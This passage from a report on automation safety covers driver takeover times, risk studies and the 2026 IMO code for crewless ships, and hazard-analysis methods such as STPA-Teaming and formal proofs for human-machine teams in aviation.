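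Monkhouse applied the method herself to driver assistance and to partial and conditional automation, and worked with engineers at the self-driving company Oxbotica to apply it to a highly automated vehicle. She calls the result a proof of concept that engineers still need to test in ordinary product development. Analysts can use the method to show that safety depends on a driver noticing something, but they need experiments to find out how often drivers notice it.

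### How quickly drivers take over

Many experiments measure how long drivers take to respond when an automated car asks them to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature. The average response time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The reviewers conclude that no single takeover time fits all situations, and a designer could support almost any assumed time by choosing a convenient study.

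The first response is also only part of a takeover. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* separates drivers' reaction time from the time they then needed to regain control. Across 540 samples, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting. Boeing's three-second assumption had a similar weakness, because the Lion Air pilots pulled on the column quickly but took much longer to deal with the cause.

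*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers with less time to respond reacted sooner, but then controlled the car more roughly and took longer to complete the takeover. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the most important predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Because drivers differ in these traits, a design based on the average driver could repeatedly fail the same people.

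Some recent cars leave drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request and then took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would do so more than two seconds after the car had left the lane. In practice, these cars depended on drivers noticing the problem before the request came.

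*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a Volvo study, tested whether drivers who are watching the road can respond in time. It put 106 drivers through three test-track experiments with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The paper concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act, and that those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object.

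If 28% of drivers crash, 72% avoid harm, well below the 90% needed for a C2 rating. The comparison is rough, because the experiment used one kind of surprise on a test track, and drivers may see no need to brake for a garbage bag. But the result is a serious problem for any design that treats an attentive driver as a reliable fallback. It also suggests that NTSB's two to four seconds in Tempe might have been too short for some operators, even if they were watching the road.

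Crash records cannot yet replace such experiments. In 2021 the US road safety regulator began requiring manufacturers to report crashes involving partly automated cars, but the reports do not include the distance driven, so crash rates cannot be calculated from them. Rules have focused on driver attention. A United Nations regulation that took effect in 2024 requires partly automated cars to check for signs that drivers are disengaged, such as where they are looking and whether their hands are on the wheel. Such monitoring could have detected that the operator in Tempe was watching her phone, but it could not have identified the problem with the Volvo drivers who looked straight at the object and waited for the car to brake.

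## 2017 to 2026: Taking the crew off the ship

The pilots and drivers in those cases were inside the machine when they had to intervene. The person responsible for a cargo ship without a crew may be at a desk hundreds of miles away. Owners want such ships because wages are a large part of the cost of running a small cargo ship, and a ship without living quarters costs less to build and holds more cargo. Supporters also expect fewer accidents, because human error is involved in about 60% to 90% of accidents at sea, depending on the estimate.

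de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, explain why those estimates may overstate the benefit. As in aviation, crews fix many equipment failures that nobody reports. If the crew can't fix one, the accident may go down as a human error. Removing the crew would then remove the error from the statistics, but not the equipment failure that came before it.

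### Replaying a hundred accidents

The MUNIN research project had concluded that an uncrewed bulk carrier would probably be safer than a conventional one. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels*, objected that MUNIN had not properly considered what happens after an accident if nobody is aboard to respond. They reviewed official reports on 100 accidents, which involved 119 vessels and killed 63 people. They chose accidents from the parts of a voyage most likely to become uncrewed, and left out most harbour accidents.

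For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely without a crew and, if it had still happened, whether the consequences would have been worse or milder.

To judge likelihood, they sorted the causes into the 21 categories of an existing scheme for accidents at sea, which range from gaps in the law to unsafe acts by individuals, and decided whether each category would be more or less of a problem on an uncrewed ship. They expected hardware faults to be more of a problem, because nobody could maintain or adjust the machinery during the voyage, and bad route planning to be less of one, because both the ship's computer and people ashore could check the plan. If some of an accident's causes would be more of a problem and others less, they rated the accident by its direct cause.

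They used a checklist to judge how the consequences would have differed without a crew. They rated an accident as worse without a crew if the real crew had needed to inspect an enclosed space, rearrange equipment by hand, work with others under time pressure, or rescue people from another ship. They rated it as milder if people had died or been seriously injured, or if having people aboard had limited the response. For example, a crew can smother a fire with carbon dioxide, but may have to wait if someone is missing and could still be inside.

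Wróbel and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fire aboard the container ship Charlotte Maersk. On 7 July 2010, the ship was three hours out of Port Klang, Malaysia, when smoke rose from its forward part. Danish investigators concluded that a container of methyl ethyl ketone peroxide, an unstable chemical, had most likely exploded after overheating in the sun. The container's position was unsafe but complied with the rules of the time.

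The crew steered out of the shipping lane, rigged hoses, released carbon dioxide into the holds below the fire, and opened some containers to put out smaller fires inside. Even with help from other ships and a firefighting aircraft, they needed at least 24 hours to bring the fire under control. Extra firefighters then stayed on board for 13 days in case it started again. The fire destroyed about 160 containers, and one crew member had breathing problems from the smoke.

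The causes were a gap in the rules and a loading plan that followed them. Nobody on the ship or ashore had a reason to refuse the container, so likelihood was rated neutral. Consequences were rated "worse". A remote operator would have been under less stress, and no firefighters would have been in danger, but the operator would have struggled to find out what was burning. Putting the fire out remotely would have been nearly impossible, because someone had to open the containers. A fixed system that could do this would have to cover the entire ship. Banning dangerous cargo from uncrewed ships would not fully solve the problem, because some shippers don't declare it.

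The table gives the results for all 100 accidents. Some figures in the last column are inferences from the descriptions of the cases.

| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely without a crew | More likely without a crew | Worse consequences without a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 18 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
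| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 51 |

Most of the groundings and collisions happened because officers were distracted, followed a bad plan or kept a poor look-out. Crew carelessness caused only six of the fires. Eleven started when cargo heated itself or something similar happened, and seven when a poorly maintained part failed.

Fire is an old hazard, and without a crew to act as a barrier, fires would start about as often as before but two-thirds of them would do more damage. If all 47 of the "less likely" accidents disappeared and nothing else changed, fires would also rise from 24% of accidents to 34%, although there would be six fewer of them.

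### How far to trust the replay

Unlike the "future incidents" that Dekker and Woods used to study free flight, these accidents happened, so nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched. But Wróbel and colleagues had to imagine the uncrewed ship. They assumed that its control system would handle most normal conditions and detect unexpected situations in ample time, then hand over to an operator ashore, an assumption they call "somewhat idealistic".

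The assumption that the imagined ship always notices other vessels in time has a large effect on the results for collisions. If a crew hit another ship because nobody was looking out, the imagined ship will avoid the collision. The figure of 16 out of 19 is therefore better evidence of how many collisions a good look-out could prevent than of how well an autonomous ship would keep a look-out. Nine of the 19 collisions happened in poor visibility, when crews had only radar to rely on. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that future ships could add infrared cameras.

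The ratings also depend on judgement. Wróbel and colleagues considered about 30% of their results fairly certain and 10% highly uncertain, with the rest in between. They do not report having a second team rate the same accidents. They acknowledge that the checklist makes it easier to rate consequences as worse than to rate them as milder, so the total of 51 may be too high.

Groundings and collisions made up 52% of the sample but 73% of accidents worldwide. Adjusting the results to match the worldwide mix raises the share of accidents that would be less likely from 47% to about 60%. The share that would have worse consequences stays at about half.

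A more serious problem is that accident reports leave out the accidents that crews prevented. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that data on prevented accidents are not publicly available. Suppose that for every 100 accidents, crews prevent another 1,000. If uncrewed ships avoided all 47 of the "less likely" accidents but failed to prevent 5% of the 1,000, the 50 new accidents would cancel out the gain. Nobody knows the real numbers. The replay is therefore stronger evidence about what happens after a fire starts than about how many accidents uncrewed ships would have.

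### Counting the lives no longer at risk

The replay gives only the direction of each change, so it cannot show how many lives an uncrewed fleet would save. De Vos and colleagues estimated this from a commercial database of 14,887 serious accidents involving cargo, fishing and service ships between 2000 and 2018. In these accidents, 3,306 people died and 1,724 ships were lost. Collisions, groundings and other navigation accidents made up 44% of the accidents but caused only 21% of the deaths.

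De Vos and colleagues compared two kinds of change. In one, ships have no crew but as many accidents as before. In the other, the crew stays on board and automation prevents some or all navigation accidents.

| Ships affected | Lives saved a year with no crew | Lives saved a year with a crew and better navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 metres | 83 | 0 to 22 |
| All cargo ships | 121 | 0 to 27 |
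| All ships in the study | 174 | 0 to 36 |

For small cargo ships, removing the crew would save almost four times as many lives as perfect navigation. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can die on an empty ship. The figure of 174 is the average number of deaths a year in the database, and saving that many lives would mean automating fishing boats and tugs, which de Vos and colleagues consider difficult. However, the real benefit could be larger, because the database leaves out workplace accidents such as falls overboard, which caused 308 of 696 deaths at sea in European figures for 2011 to 2018.

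De Vos and colleagues also assumed that fires, floods and breakdowns would not become more common, because regulators would not accept ships on which they did. This assumption is a condition for approving such ships, and the replay raises the question of whether anyone can meet it.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different losses. If the Charlotte Maersk had sailed without a crew, the fire might have destroyed far more cargo, or the whole ship, without injuring anyone on board. An uncrewed ship could therefore be much better for seafarers even if it burned more often, but worse for the owner, the insurer or a nearby coast.

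Navigation accidents caused 513 of the 1,724 ship losses. If automation prevented all of them, a 42% rise in losses from other causes would cancel the gain. If it prevented half, a 21% rise would be enough.

People on other vessels also remain at risk. In some of the collisions that Wróbel and colleagues studied, one crew had to abandon ship and another vessel picked up the survivors. An uncrewed ship might not be able to rescue people. Uncrewed ships may share the sea with cruise ships, yachts and fishing boats indefinitely, so the problem won't end once all cargo ships are autonomous.

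Neither study deals with a ship that keeps a small crew, although this could be a common intermediate step. De Vos and colleagues note that automating navigation alone removes only a few people. Those who remain would still be exposed to a fire, with fewer colleagues to help fight it. Reducing the crew gradually could therefore be more dangerous for the people left on board than keeping a full crew or removing everyone.

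### A risk tool without failure probabilities

Regulators had to decide whether to approve such ships before any had a long safety record. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) hired DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, to develop a method called the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). EMSA was concerned that without specific rules, countries that register ships might interpret the requirements differently and accept different levels of safety. DNV tested the method on several ship designs and revised it repeatedly. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, Revision 4.2, which was published in April 2025 and has five parts.

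**Describing the automation.** The analyst breaks a voyage down into phases, operations, functions and individual control actions. For example, arrival in port is a phase, docking is an operation, manoeuvring is a function and adjusting speed is a control action. For each action, the analyst names one person or piece of software as responsible and lists the other systems the action depends on.

**Finding hazards.** The analyst applies eight guide words to each action, much as in STPA. "Not provided", for example, could mean that the ship fails to slow down. The analyst pairs each guide word with six types of cause, such as a random hardware failure or an operator's mistake, which gives 48 combinations for each function. The analyst can merge combinations that would have the same effects and need the same protection.

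A failure to slow down causes an accident only if there is something to hit. In RBAT, the presence of such an obstacle is an enabling condition, and the analyst rates how often the ship is exposed to it. Exposure is high if the condition is present for more than 10% of that phase of the voyage, medium for 1% to 10%, and low for less than 1%. The analyst also notes any restrictions, such as a harbour speed limit of 5 knots, and then rates the worst realistic outcome if nothing else intervenes, with separate ratings for harm to people, the environment and the ship, and for delays.

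In RBAT, the analyst looks first for protection within the system, such as a switch to backup equipment, and then for independent protection, including people. A measure does not count if the original failure would also disable it. RBAT distinguishes a person who watches continuously from one who waits for an alert, because the person watching may already understand the situation when there is little time to act. The analyst rates the protections' effectiveness from low to extremely high.

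**Evaluating the risk.** The analyst uses the severity and the effectiveness of the protections to look up the risk in one of three matrices, one for each level of exposure. The analyst then checks how the result depends on supervision, for instance when two ships under the same supervisor enter harbour at once.

Finally, the analyst identifies further measures to control the risk and records the assumptions behind the assessment. The preferred measure is to design out the hazard, and the last resort is to restrict how the ship operates.

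RBAT's standard method does not estimate how often the original failure will happen. Kvinnesland and colleagues explain that analysts cannot easily estimate the likelihood of failures caused by design errors or by unexpected interactions between parts that all work. STPA's developers had raised the same objection to using probabilities. RBAT does allow an alternative approach if the analyst has credible evidence that a failure is unlikely.

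Exposure accounts for part of what this leaves out, since a ship that spends most of a phase near other vessels gets a different rating from one that rarely meets any. But exposure measures only how often a failure would be dangerous, so a ship whose engine controls fail every week could get the same rating as one whose controls fail once in ten years.

RBAT is better suited to showing what changes when the crew leaves. An analyst could apply it to the Charlotte Maersk with and without a crew. Exposure is high in both cases because the flammable cargo is on board for the whole voyage. With nobody on board, an unchecked fire is less severe for people but just as severe for the ship. The protections are weaker because there is no crew to fight the fire with hoses. The risk to people should therefore fall while the risk to the ship rises, and RBAT can show both changes because it rates severity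 separately for each.

Like STPA, this works only if the analyst knows what the crew did. In one of the replayed accidents, the crew could deal with a cargo problem only because someone noticed a smell.

### Supervising ships from the shore

Wróbel and colleagues point out that taking the crew off a ship moves the opportunity for human error to a control centre, where operators may have too many displays to follow and still lack a clear sense of what the ship is doing. They cannot feel the ship roll or smell smoke. They depend on sensors that could be wrong and displays that could be out of date, as with the crane's frozen video link.

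A centre can also save money by having one person supervise several ships, as some companies do with driverless cars. Suppose two ships each need the operator's full attention 5% of the time. If these needs arise independently, both ships will need the operator at once 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. But a storm or a failed satellite link could affect both ships together, so the real figure could be much higher. Ships with their own officers on board don't compete for an operator's attention in this way, and an analysis of one ship at a time would miss the hazard.

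### The international code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships with remote or autonomous functions, including those that still carry a crew. It is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. Its basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

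The code requires a risk assessment but leaves the choice of method open. A footnote lists STPA and RBAT, which the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* had proposed for the code in 2023. If the assumptions behind an approval change, the operator should repeat the relevant part of the assessment. The code gives the example of a control centre that is approved to run one ship and then takes on a second.

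The code does not limit how many ships one person can supervise. Each ship needs its own document on minimum staffing, and a centre that runs several ships needs a work-sharing plan approved by every country involved. Alerts should be grouped by ship, and operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. Only one location at a time should be able to control a ship, which should prevent conflicting orders like those that led to the Überlingen collision.

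Under the code, every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore. Operators should know the state of the link to the ship and have ample time and enough information to take over. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. Decades of research on monitoring and takeovers suggest that nobody can guarantee this, however well trained the operators are.

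In addition to relying on operators, the code calls for a ship to enter a planned fallback state, such as stopping or dropping anchor, when it can no longer operate within its limits. This is a sensible response to a lost link or a navigation fault, but it does not put out a fire on board.

The chapter on fire covers several of the problems that the replay exposed. Under it, a ship should have independent ways to detect and confirm a fire, and a way to find where it started. Operators should be able to control the extinguishing systems remotely and monitor smoke and the temperature of neighbouring spaces. Outside firefighters should receive information from the ship, though in mid-ocean they may be days away. The code sets goals and leaves the solutions to designers, so it does not specify how a ship should reach a fire inside a closed container, as the Charlotte Maersk's crew did by hand.

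Under the code, a ship should also have a plan for helping people in distress, equipment they can use without a crew, and somewhere safe for them to stay. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. An uncrewed ship that picked up a survivor would break the literal wording of this rule.

There is still time to fix such problems. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that few ships operate remotely or entirely without a crew, although successful tests are becoming more common. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Before that, it plans to collect data on how the voluntary code works in practice. A working group was due to start designing this phase in December 2026.

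The group's choice of data will determine whether the mandatory code rests on better evidence than the replay did. If shipping companies report only accidents, regulators will still not know how many of them a crew would have prevented. They would also need records of the times an operator ashore stepped in and no accident followed, and similar records from ships that still have crews.

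## 2019 to 2026: Hazard analysis for teams that share control

The shipping code prevents conflicting orders by letting only one location control a ship at a time. Aircraft designers are working on teams that would not fit this rule because people and machines would share commands, hand tasks to one another and change roles during a flight. Such teams could keep crews out of danger and let one person do work that used to need several. But a command that is safe on its own can become dangerous because of what a teammate is doing or has stopped doing. Since 2019, researchers have been adapting hazard analysis to find these dangerous combinations of actions and omissions.

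### Drone wingmen and drone fleets

The US Air Force's research laboratory hopes to develop a drone that can fly as a fighter pilot's wingman. It could manoeuvre in conditions that a crewed aircraft can't, carry out long searches that would bore a person, and come under fire without risking a life. In *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (2019), Robertson used STPA to examine such a team. Earlier studies of autonomous drones had relied on FMEA and fault trees, which Robertson argued measured reliability instead of safety. With STPA, Robertson could trace each safety requirement back to a hazard and a loss. The analysis also covered security, because an enemy who intercepted the team's images or messages could wreck the mission and prepare a counterattack.

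*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) studies the shift from several operators controlling one drone to newer designs in which one operator supervises several drones. In the system it models, the operator sets the mission's goals, software called a fleet controller proposes a plan for all the drones, and the operator approves or rejects it.

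In early research, one person could control only four or five vehicles directly but could supervise about twelve. The gain in capacity therefore depends on the software. If it fails with twelve drones in the air, the operator may have to control all of them directly, more than twice the number one person could handle in that research.

The analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. Several scenarios explain how an operator might approve a good plan too late:

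- A plan becomes urgent while it is waiting for approval, and nothing alerts the operator.
- The fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator can never finish checking one version before the next arrives.
- The operator approves the plan in time, but conditions change before the drones carry it out.

The endless review is a new hazard, because operators who flew the drones themselves had no stream of plans to approve. It can also appear when an organisation adds drones and changes nothing else. Suppose each drone triggers a revised plan every three minutes, at evenly staggered times. Four drones produce a revision every 45 seconds, and twelve produce one every 15 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check a plan can keep up with four drones, but with twelve will never finish a check before the next revision arrives. This happens without any failure, since the software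 is improving the plan and the operator is checking it carefully.

Designers could freeze the plan while the operator reads it, but the drones might then carry out a plan that no longer suits the situation. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the STPA after each design change.

Ordinary STPA works reasonably well for one operator supervising one fleet controller. It helps less when two controllers can give the same commands, because each unsafe control action names a single controller. For example, a copilot who does not lower the landing gear has done nothing dangerous if the captain has already lowered it, but if each expects the other to do it, the aircraft lands with its gear up. An analyst can mention the captain when describing the context, but the method doesn't require anyone to check every combination of the two pilots' actions.

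### How STPA-Teaming describes a team

Kopeikin, who had worked on the fleet study, developed a method that does require this, called STPA-Teaming. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, supervised by Leveson, describes the method. The analyst first describes how the team is organised, using seven dimensions from *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023).

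| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial |
| Connectivity | Linked to the whole team, to part of it, or to nobody |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation only, or none |
| Roles | Fixed in advance, changing, or improvised |
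| Origin | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in the field |

These dimensions affect which mistakes are possible. Two drones that exchange messages can agree on which goes first. If they can only observe each other, each has to infer the other's intent, and if they have no information about each other, each has to predict it.

The analyst then looks for nine kinds of collaboration, which Kopeikin calls dynamics. To illustrate them, suppose a pilot in a helicopter and an uncrewed helicopter fight a wildfire together. Each aircraft has a water tank and a camera.

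| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Teammates understand the situation in compatible ways | Both know which road the ground crew will use to escape |
| Lateral coordination | Teammates arrange their actions without one commanding the other | They agree who will drop water first |
| Mutually closing control loops | One teammate provides what another needs to control something | The drone films where the pilot's water lands, so the pilot can correct the next drop |
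| Shared authority | More than one teammate can give the same command | Either can drop water on the same spot |
| Transfer of authority | One teammate hands control to another | The pilot leaves to refill and the drone takes over |
| Dynamic authority | The commands a teammate may give change | The drone may drop without permission once the ground crew has left |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes | A commander on the ground replaces the pilot as the drone's supervisor |
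| Dynamic membership | Teammates join or leave | A second drone arrives |
| Dynamic connectivity | The links within the team change | A ridge blocks the radio |

Kopeikin and colleagues used this scheme to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. They found examples of all nine dynamics, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already in service. Most of the examples came from writing about teaming, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the dynamics are in aviation as a whole. But it does suggest that accident records from current aircraft will contain little evidence about the combinations of dynamics that designers are planning.

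Kopeikin also builds the dynamics into the control structure by giving each controller models of its teammates, other controllers and the surroundings, in addition to the usual process model. For example, a pilot who knows exactly where the fire is may still make a dangerous drop because he or she mistakenly believes the drone's tank is empty.

### Sixteen combinations over a wildfire

The main addition to STPA is a search for unsafe combinations of control actions. If each of two controllers can give or withhold each of two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In the wildfire example, the commands are to film the drop zone and to drop water.

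Suppose the fire is about to reach the ground crew's escape road, so someone has to drop water now. Falling water can injure a person, so at least one camera must be on the drop zone. If both helicopters drop on the same spot at once, they could collide.

| | Drone does neither | Drone films | Drone drops | Drone films and drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot does neither** | Fire reaches road | Fire reaches road | Blind drop | Safe |
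| **Pilot films** | Fire reaches road | Fire reaches road | Safe | Safe |
| **Pilot drops** | Blind drop | Safe | Possible collision | Possible collision |
| **Pilot films and drops** | Safe | Safe | Possible collision | Possible collision |

Ten of the sixteen combinations are unsafe. The row in which the pilot drops without filming contains a blind drop, a safe drop and two possible collisions, so an analyst who looked only at the pilot could not tell whether the action was safe. But the table doesn't show how often each combination would occur, and a well-trained team might almost never produce an unsafe one.

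Kopeikin's procedure covers four ways in which authority within a team can cause trouble.

**Gaps.** Nobody gives a necessary command. The pilot and the drone might each leave the filming to the other.

An **overlap** occurs when two controllers act on the same thing at once, as when both helicopters drop water. The crew at Überlingen received opposite orders because TCAS and the air traffic controller had overlapping authority.

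**Transfers.** A command gets lost or repeated during a handover. The pilot may leave to refill before the drone is ready to take over.

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a mismatch in which one teammate has the authority to act and another is responsible for the result. Its example is small electric aircraft that take off vertically, which can be hard to control when they slow down to hover. Designers have therefore proposed an automatic hover mode. If the aircraft enters that mode by itself, the pilot has to keep checking what it is doing, which adds work during a difficult part of the flight.

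Handovers depend on timing, which the sixteen combinations leave out. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore use another table, with eight rows, to cover the order in which two controllers start and stop their commands. In one row, a controller ends its command before the other starts a different one. For example, if the pilot films the drop zone, reports that it is clear and turns away before the drone makes its drop, nobody will notice a firefighter who then walks into the zone.

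If each of *n* controllers can give or withhold each of *m* commands, there are 2^(*n* × *m*) combinations, so the number grows quickly. Three controllers with four commands have 4,096 combinations, and four controllers with five commands have 1,048,576.

Kopeikin manages this growth through abstraction, considering the team in broad terms before adding detail, and uses an algorithm to automate part of the work. In the wildfire table, the analyst can first ask only whether anyone gives each command, ignoring who gives it. That leaves four cases: the team does nothing, only films, only drops, or does both. Every combination in the first three cases is unsafe, which settles seven of the sixteen cells at once. The analyst has to distinguish the pilot's commands from the drone's only in the remaining nine, of which six are safe and three could lead to a collision. For four controllers with five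 commands, the same first pass has 32 cases.

An analyst who stops at the broad level can also miss hazards. In all nine of those cells, someone is filming and someone is dropping water, so the cells look safe at that level and the analyst would miss the collisions. Neogi and colleagues likewise point out that adding detail exposes unsafe combinations that abstraction would hide.

For each unsafe combination, the analyst looks for causes within each controller, in how the controllers work together, and in the equipment and links around them. Both helicopters might drop water at the same time because the pilot misjudges how much water the drone has left, because the team has no rule about who goes first, or because they lose contact just after changing the plan.

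Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had already been through a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. According to Neogi and colleagues, nobody had previously considered such factors systematically. The result shows that the extra steps can add to the analysis of a realistic system, but it is weak evidence that STPA-Teaming is better than the alternatives, because Kopeikin also developed the method and a second analysis of a complex system may well find something new whatever the method. A fairer test would give two teams of analysts the same system and amount of time, with only one team using the extra steps.

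Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that send data to each other by laser. The aircraft must keep a clear line of sight and aim precisely while both are moving, so neither can maintain the link alone. Bishop found that flawed coordination, as well as component failures, could break the link, which would mean a loss of communication rather than life. Bishop used these findings to recommend requirements while the system was still an early concept, when changing the design is cheap.

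### Examining each exchange

Larwood and colleagues study what passes between a person and a machine instead of which commands they combine. They build on earlier research that describes each teammate's work as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds. In their diagram, an arrow marks each place where one teammate's action produces something the other observes, such as the landing order the AI recommends at their imaginary airport.

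The analyst asks two sets of questions about each arrow, one about the machine's output and one about the person's intentions. The controller might use the recommendation as its designers intended, use it wrongly, abuse it, or stop using it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Property | Question | Possible problem at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | Some landing orders put aircraft too close together |
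| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Small aircraft usually get the longest delays |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two controllers with identical traffic get different advice |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | A one-minute delay reshuffles ten aircraft |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | A guess looks the same as a reliable recommendation |
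| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operational design domain? | The advice becomes useless when snow closes a runway |

The analyst then traces each problem through the diagram. If the controller can't understand a recommendation, the AI may have received unfamiliar data that it can't handle, or small changes in the traffic may keep altering its recommendation. Later parts of the system can reduce the problem or make it worse. For example, the software could keep its existing recommendation until a new one would save at least two minutes, which would protect the controller from constant small changes but might delay a useful one.

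Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice. This might reveal, before an accident, that a controller has begun to accept all advice or none of it.

Johnson and colleagues had used STPA to find much the same problem in their drone fleet, where the plan changed too quickly for the operator to check. The pathway is more believable because two groups found it with different methods, though neither tested it with real operators. Their agreement also suggests that being systematic may matter more than which method is used. Mylius, who applied STPA to frontier AI, accepts that other systematic approaches might have found similar causes.

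The two methods miss different problems. If the pilot and drone over the wildfire both drop water without telling each other, no arrow connects those actions, so an analyst who examines only the arrows may never consider them together. The table of combinations includes the double drop whether or not the two communicate. But its entries record only whether someone gives a command, so they don't prompt the analyst to ask whether the pilot can understand the drone's messages. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their questions are complete, and they intend the method to be used alongside established safety and human factors analysis.

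### Proving that a team follows its rules

Another approach is to prove mathematically that a team will behave in a certain way. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues tried this in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) with an air taxi flown by a pilot and a software copilot. The aircraft could find its position from GPS, lidar (which measures distances with a laser), or an inertial unit that tracks its movement.

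Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable. When the GPS position differed too much from the other two, the copilot warned the pilot and recommended another sensor. The copilot changed the active sensor only if the pilot agreed.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote requirements for the pilot and the copilot in formal logic. They then used a computer program to prove that the team had nine properties, as long as both teammates met their requirements:

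(pilot meets requirements) AND (copilot meets requirements) → team has the nine properties

One property was that the active sensor would not change if the pilot disagreed with the warning. The proof covers every situation that the model can represent, whereas a simulation tests only some of them.

The researchers also translated the copilot's code into a form that another program could check. The proofs and simulations revealed nine mistakes: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. In one case, the copilot missed the pilot's answer to a warning. In another, it could recommend a different sensor without checking that the new one was reliable.

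The checking could itself go wrong. An incorrectly declared variable allowed the program to prove properties that should have failed. The code also did not match the original model exactly, because the researchers had developed the two in parallel. For some requirements, they could check only the closest equivalent in the code.

A larger limitation is the requirement that the pilot answer every warning about a sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a person the way they can on software. An interface can enforce some of them, for instance by disabling the "abort landing" button when the aircraft isn't landing, but it can't make a busy pilot answer a warning. The researchers left the problem of late or missing answers to future work.

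Under the team's rules, the copilot changes sensors only when the pilot agrees, so if the pilot did not respond, the aircraft would keep navigating by the unreliable sensor. If a warning appeared on one flight in ten and the pilot missed one warning in 100, one flight in 1,000 would fall outside the proof. The proof would still cover a flight on which the pilot wrongly rejected a warning, and the property that protects the pilot's authority would guarantee that the mistake took effect.

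Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. A formal model puts such an assumption in writing, so reviewers can challenge it and researchers can test it in a simulator, but the model doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

According to Neogi and colleagues, the project later added a copilot that learned how large a position error had to be before the pilot wanted a warning. The preferences it learned settled after about 35 of 50 trials with a scripted pilot, but the final values could depend on the starting values. It gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different types of error and phases of flight. The researchers also proved that this system met their requirements, but they warn that a learning component may no longer meet its specification when it works with someone whose preferences differ from those it learned.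 Replacing one pilot with another could therefore bring back a hazard that the designers thought they had controlled.

A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to list. Neogi and colleagues describe research at Iowa State University, which found that engineers can't rely on a verified model if it omits a dangerous scenario. The Iowa State researchers developed an extension called STPA+ to look for omissions caused by wrongly defined safety constraints, poorly constrained process models and badly designed controllers. It makes sense to do a hazard analysis first to find the dangerous combinations, then use a formal proof to check whether the design prevents them.

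### Monitoring a delivery service

None of these methods shows how often a teammate will notice a problem. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University investigated this for NASA by simulating a drone service that delivered cookies. Neogi and colleagues report that five electric drones made 30 deliveries and 60 flights in the simulated day. One drone had a weakened battery and, unless somebody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

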